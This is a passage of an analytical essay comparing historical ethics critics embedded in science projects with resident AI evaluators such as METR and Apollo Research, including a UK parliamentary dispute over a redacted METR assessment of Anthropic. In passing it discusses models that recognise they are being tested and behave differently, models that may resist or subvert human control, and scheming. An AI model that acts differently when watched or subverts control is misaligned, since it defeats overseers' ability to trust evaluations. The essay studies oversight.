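The largest changes to a host's plans all involved someone with power over the host. The Department of Energy began paying for ethics after a senator publicly questioned the department. The employment commission changed its position on genetic tests after a Senate committee and the Justice Department joined the argument. Neuroscientists who appealed to the European Commission got the Human Brain Project's management restructured within about a year. The project's ethicists had not attempted this and had no means of doing it.

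But outside allies act for their own reasons, and a critic can inform them but can't control them. NSF made the Berkeley center accept ethicists and later forced out their leader. Congress protected the ELSI grants, but the members of Congress who wanted practical results helped push the working group toward policy work it had no authority to do.

A British parliamentary inquiry is now testing how much such an ally can do for resident evaluators. It began on October 13 with testimony from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November assessment. A week later White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s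 Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He acknowledged a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Because METR had the right to disclose that evidence was missing, the committee could ask for something specific. So far Anthropic has given the committee an explanation but no evidence.

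### Features that were necessary, and features that conflict

No feature appears in every case of influence, partly because each level of influence has different requirements. Changing how a researcher does a task required a critic who was present before the task was done and a host who was willing to listen. Fisher's visitors had both but little else. Influencing rules outside the project required a critic with the right to publish and an official who wanted the findings, but not access to the laboratory.

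Neither good access nor freedom to publish was enough in any of these cases to get a host to do something it would rather not do. When a host made a significant sacrifice, a law, a funder or a government body was usually behind the request. The decision to recruit more DNA donors comes closest to an exception because it arguably slowed the sequencing. But the agencies also had a strong interest in avoiding a scandal over the first donor's privacy, and the critics could appeal to that interest.

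Funding, secure appointments and technical skill look more like supporting conditions. Secure funding lets a critic stay for years, but somebody still has to want her findings. A secure job, such as a tenured professorship, makes it easier to deliver bad news, but the host can ignore it just as easily. Technical skill lets a critic find faults that others have missed, but the host decides whether to fix them.

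In most of the cases, working closely with scientists made it harder to stay independent of them. Fisher and colleagues report that the main complaint about collaborative methods is that social scientists lose critical distance. One version is that they get to collaborate in exchange for loyalty to the direction the experts have already chosen. The laboratory visits fit this description fairly well, since visitors who were meant to show that social scientists do not slow research down could hardly argue that a laboratory should drop its main project. Human Practices, which kept more distance from the scientists, lost its place.

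A broad mandate makes it harder to get something done. The genome working group was responsible for all of genetics and met a few times a year. The visitors at OpenAI had three weeks to attack a single monitoring system, and they got a clear result. But a critic with a narrow job may never learn of a problem outside it.

### Limits of the comparison

Eleven rows are too few to separate eight explanations, and the features also occur together. ELSI grantees differed from the working group in money, job security, publishing rights and access, so any of the four could explain the difference in what they achieved. The comparison between the years before and after 1997 has the same weakness, because the advisers and the director's priorities changed in the same years that the science moved from mapping toward medicine.

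Participants wrote most of the accounts. Fisher reported on his own method, Bennett on his own removal from influence, and the brain project's ethics director on its ethics program. The last column therefore records only what somebody chose to document, and there may have been some influence even where a cell reads "none".

Apart from the banks, every host in the table chose to admit its critics or accepted them as a condition of a grant, so what worked with these hosts might not work with one that wanted no critics. A documented change is also not necessarily valuable. Fisher and colleagues concede that critics may fairly ask whether even demonstrable changes are worth the time both sides put into them, and they point to Fisher's project as an attempt to find out.

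### Where the analogy with AI companies holds

Resident evaluators' hosts already accept the goal, an advantage that most of the ethicists lacked. Fisher and colleagues also sort their four approaches by whether they support the values that experts already hold or bring in new ones. Human Practices brought in new values and had to persuade biologists that "flourishing" was their concern. METR mostly measures Anthropic against risks that Anthropic has said it worries about. Evaluators are therefore closer to value sensitive design, which often adds expertise in support of a project's existing aims.

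This makes it easier for companies to admit evaluators and harder to dismiss their findings as irrelevant. It also narrows the questions evaluators are likely to ask. An evaluator invited to test whether a model resists control isn't specifically asked to consider whether the company should train a stronger one, just as the genome program never considered whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

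The hazards of AI are easier to measure than the questions about race, nature or a good life that divided ethicists from biologists, but they are harder to measure than this comparison suggests. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI nascent "to put it generously", and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Apollo Research lists a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. Biologists studying a bacterium in a sewer pipe don't face this problem, but bank examiners do, because bankers also change their behavior when they know they are being examined, and examiners have never fully solved it.

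Deciding how much risk is acceptable still requires a value judgment. More measurement could narrow the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over whether the July models had reached an early warning threshold, but it could not settle how cautious a company ought to be near that threshold.

### Where it fails

Commercial secrecy is a much larger obstacle than it was in publicly funded science. The genome project existed to publish a sequence, so its critics could get the main results, though they had trouble getting internal documents. AI companies often keep their main results secret. Banking is a better comparison, but a bank examiner reports the bank's secrets to a public authority, whereas no public authority is entitled to see what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment under the agreement between them. The only guaranteed reader of Transluce's full report is part of the host's own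 structure.

Speed is another difference. The working group and its allies needed about three years to change the employment commission's position, and the result was still useful because the law and the tests had changed little. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models almost four months later. If a company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a review that takes that long is out of date when it appears. Slow scholarship like the work the ELSI grants funded can still shape laws, but it can't help with a decision a company will make next week.

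The evaluators also come from the same small professional community as the people they evaluate. Anthropic requires them to be expert in testing the most advanced models, including in how such tests can mislead, and that expertise is easiest to acquire by working at or with an AI company. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its residency there, including a joint test of training meant to stop models from scheming. It now has to judge whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting control. Its earlier work should help it know where to look, but an outsider might still prefer that the team include someone who had never worked with OpenAI.

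Ethicists in laboratories didn't share the scientists' training or, usually, their friends, and the scientists found it easy to ignore them. Engineers at an AI company are more likely to listen to METR. The danger is that evaluators and engineers will agree on something because they learned it in the same places, without either group noticing.

Finally, the evaluators lack the backing of a public funder. Congress, NSF and the European Commission each used their power over a host's budget, though not always to the critics' benefit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI raise their money privately. Evaluators can partly make up for this by working without the host. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past evaluations of Chinese models by DeepSeek and Qwen, done with no company involvement. The developers had released those models for anyone to run. METR has needed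 a partnership to evaluate the leading American models, and even with a released model, evaluators can't see how the developer trained it.

A legislature could supply the missing outside power, and not all the companies oppose this. White wrote to Byrne that Amodei had just proposed five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But in the same letter she declined to show a legislature the evidence on how close her company had come to recursive self-improvement.
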